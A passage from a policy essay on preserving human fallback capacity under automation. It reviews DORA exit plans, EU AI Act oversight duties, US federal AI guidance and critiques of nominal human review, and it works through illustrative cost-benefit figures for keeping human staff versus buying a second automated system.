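Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan how they would leave any technology supplier whose services support critical or important functions. The firm must identify alternatives and set out how it would move its data and operations to another supplier or back in-house. It must document this plan, test it and review it periodically. The supplier's contract must also provide for a transition period during which the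 service continues.

This is a good defence against a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but it doesn't require a return to human work. A bank could satisfy the rule by switching from one fraud-detection system to another while its last human investigators retire. If most banks named the same few suppliers as their alternatives, those suppliers might not be able to serve them all at once.

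The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* proposes that government agencies plan "retirement strategies" for their AI systems. It warns that if a court found one AI-based enforcement action unlawful, the ruling could taint years of other actions that relied on the same system. Robodebt ended in a similar way. A plan for such a ruling would need to cover how many past decisions people might have to review, where the reviewers would come from, and what records they would need. It would also need updating whenever the agency cut staff, because a plan that assumes 200 investigators would not work with 20.

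### Duties to oversee AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include many decisions about public benefits, policing and migration. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

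These duties don't yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues found in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the technical standard on human oversight was still a confidential working draft in April. The EU's AI Office had also not issued guidance on AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the EU AI Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

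Article 14 requires someone who can stop the system, but it doesn't require anyone who can do the work afterwards. A benefits agency could comply with one well-trained supervisor and no caseworkers. The supervisor will be very reluctant to stop the system if that means claimants don't get paid.

The White House budget office replaced its AI guidance for federal agencies in April 2025. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. According to The Regulatory Review's essay, waivers are more likely under the new guidance because it emphasizes speed so heavily.

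The earlier guidance, from 2024, had a requirement that was more useful for preserving capacity, but the 2025 guidance dropped it. Agencies had to let people opt out of certain AI decisions and deal with a human instead, where practicable. To offer that choice, an agency has to employ people who know how to make the decision.

### Can the reviewer judge anything?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies that called for it and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice from the software, override good advice, and can rarely tell the two apart. Having a reviewer also makes a flawed system look safe and gives the agency someone to blame.

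Green would require an agency to justify its decision to use an algorithm, and to produce evidence that people can oversee the system in the way proposed, before using it. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. The weather offices had a similar procedure, and their history suggests that an agency can collect objections for 60 days and still approve nearly everything. Public review needs good evidence and a decision-maker who is willing to refuse approval.

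Organisations can test whether a reviewer has any real power. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't exercise independent judgement. They propose measuring how long reviewers spend on each case, how many planted errors they catch, and how often they override the system or refer a case upwards. They also want organisations to check afterwards whether reviewers could change outcomes.

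The planted errors are the most informative part because approval rates barely distinguish a perfect reviewer from one who approves everything. If an AI system is right 99% of the time, the perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its decisions and the other will approve 100%. If the agency plants 50 errors, the perfect reviewer will catch all of them and the other will catch none. A reviewer who catches 30 probably has a true detection rate between 46% and 74%, which is precise enough to act on.

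Kasneci and Kasneci present this idea as a perspective and have not tried it in an agency. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real mistakes, and someone has to know the right answers. Reviewers may also become more alert if they know about the test. Robodebt's compliance officers found that catching an error is not enough, so an agency should also test what happens after a reviewer objects, for example by tracking how many objections led to a pause and how long that took.

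### What a human fallback is worth

The following example uses invented figures to show when a fallback is worth its cost.

Suppose a fallback team costs $15 million a year, about 100 people at $150,000 each. If the automation fails so badly that the institution has to return to human work, the team can restore the service in six months. Without the team, this takes five years. Each year without capacity costs the public $300 million. The fallback therefore saves 4.5 years, worth $1.35 billion, each time such a failure happens. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of failure is higher than

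$15 million ÷ (4.5 × $300 million) ≈ 1.1%.

This works out to roughly one failure every 90 years. A failure counts only if it takes the automation away for years, as a court ruling or the discovery of a fault that nobody can fix might do. Ordinary outages don't count, because the institution can wait for engineers to repair the system.

The answer depends heavily on how long training takes. Suppose the five years consist of two years to recruit people and find enough places for them, then three years to train them.

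| Time to train one person | Recovery without the fallback | Time saved | Fallback pays if yearly chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.25 years | 1.75 years | 2.9% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 2.5 years | 2.0% |
| 3 years | 5 years | 4.5 years | 1.1% |
| 5 years | 7 years | 6.5 years | 0.8% |

*Illustrative figures. The fallback team always needs six months to restore the service.*

A fallback for coastal lookouts is therefore much harder to justify than one for air traffic controllers, even if the two systems are equally reliable.

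The threshold depends as much on the other assumptions. If the yearly loss is $30 million instead of $300 million, the threshold rises to 11%. Few agencies have a good estimate of that loss. If capacity returns steadily during the rebuilding instead of all at once at the end, the average loss halves and the threshold doubles to 2.2%. The fallback staff can also do useful work while they wait. If their share of cases and their checks on the machine are worth $9 million a year, the net cost of the fallback is $6 million and the threshold falls to 0.4%.

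No institution can learn from its own experience whether its annual risk is above or below 1.1%. A system would have to run for about 270 years without such a failure to rule out a risk that high with 95% confidence. Regulators could get the same evidence in ten years by pooling the records of 27 similar systems, if none of them had such a failure. Until then, the risk has to be estimated, and an institution that stands to save $15 million a year has a reason to underestimate it.

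### When a second machine is the better purchase

A second automated system may do the same job for less. Suppose it costs $5 million a year, can take over immediately, and prevents the whole five-year loss of $1.5 billion when it works. If the first system has a 2% chance of failing each year, the human fallback saves $27 million a year on average, or $12 million after its cost. The second system saves up to $30 million a year on average, or $25 million after its cost. It is still the better purchase if it works in at least 57% of the cases where the first system fails.

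If the chance of failure is 1% a year, the human fallback costs more than it saves, but the second system is worth its cost if it works in more than a third of failures. Keeping people on standby may therefore be a waste of money for a simple task with a well-understood backup.

The 57% matters because a second system is little help when it fails for the same reason as the first, as the backup at NATS did. A court ban on automated decisions, for example, would stop both systems. Suppose half of the serious failures affect both systems and the second system works in all the others. At a 2% yearly chance of serious failure, the second system is then worth $10 million a year after its cost, slightly less than the people. Paying for both the second system and the people would be worth $8.5 million, less than either alone, because each would often be standing by for a failure that the other could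 handle.
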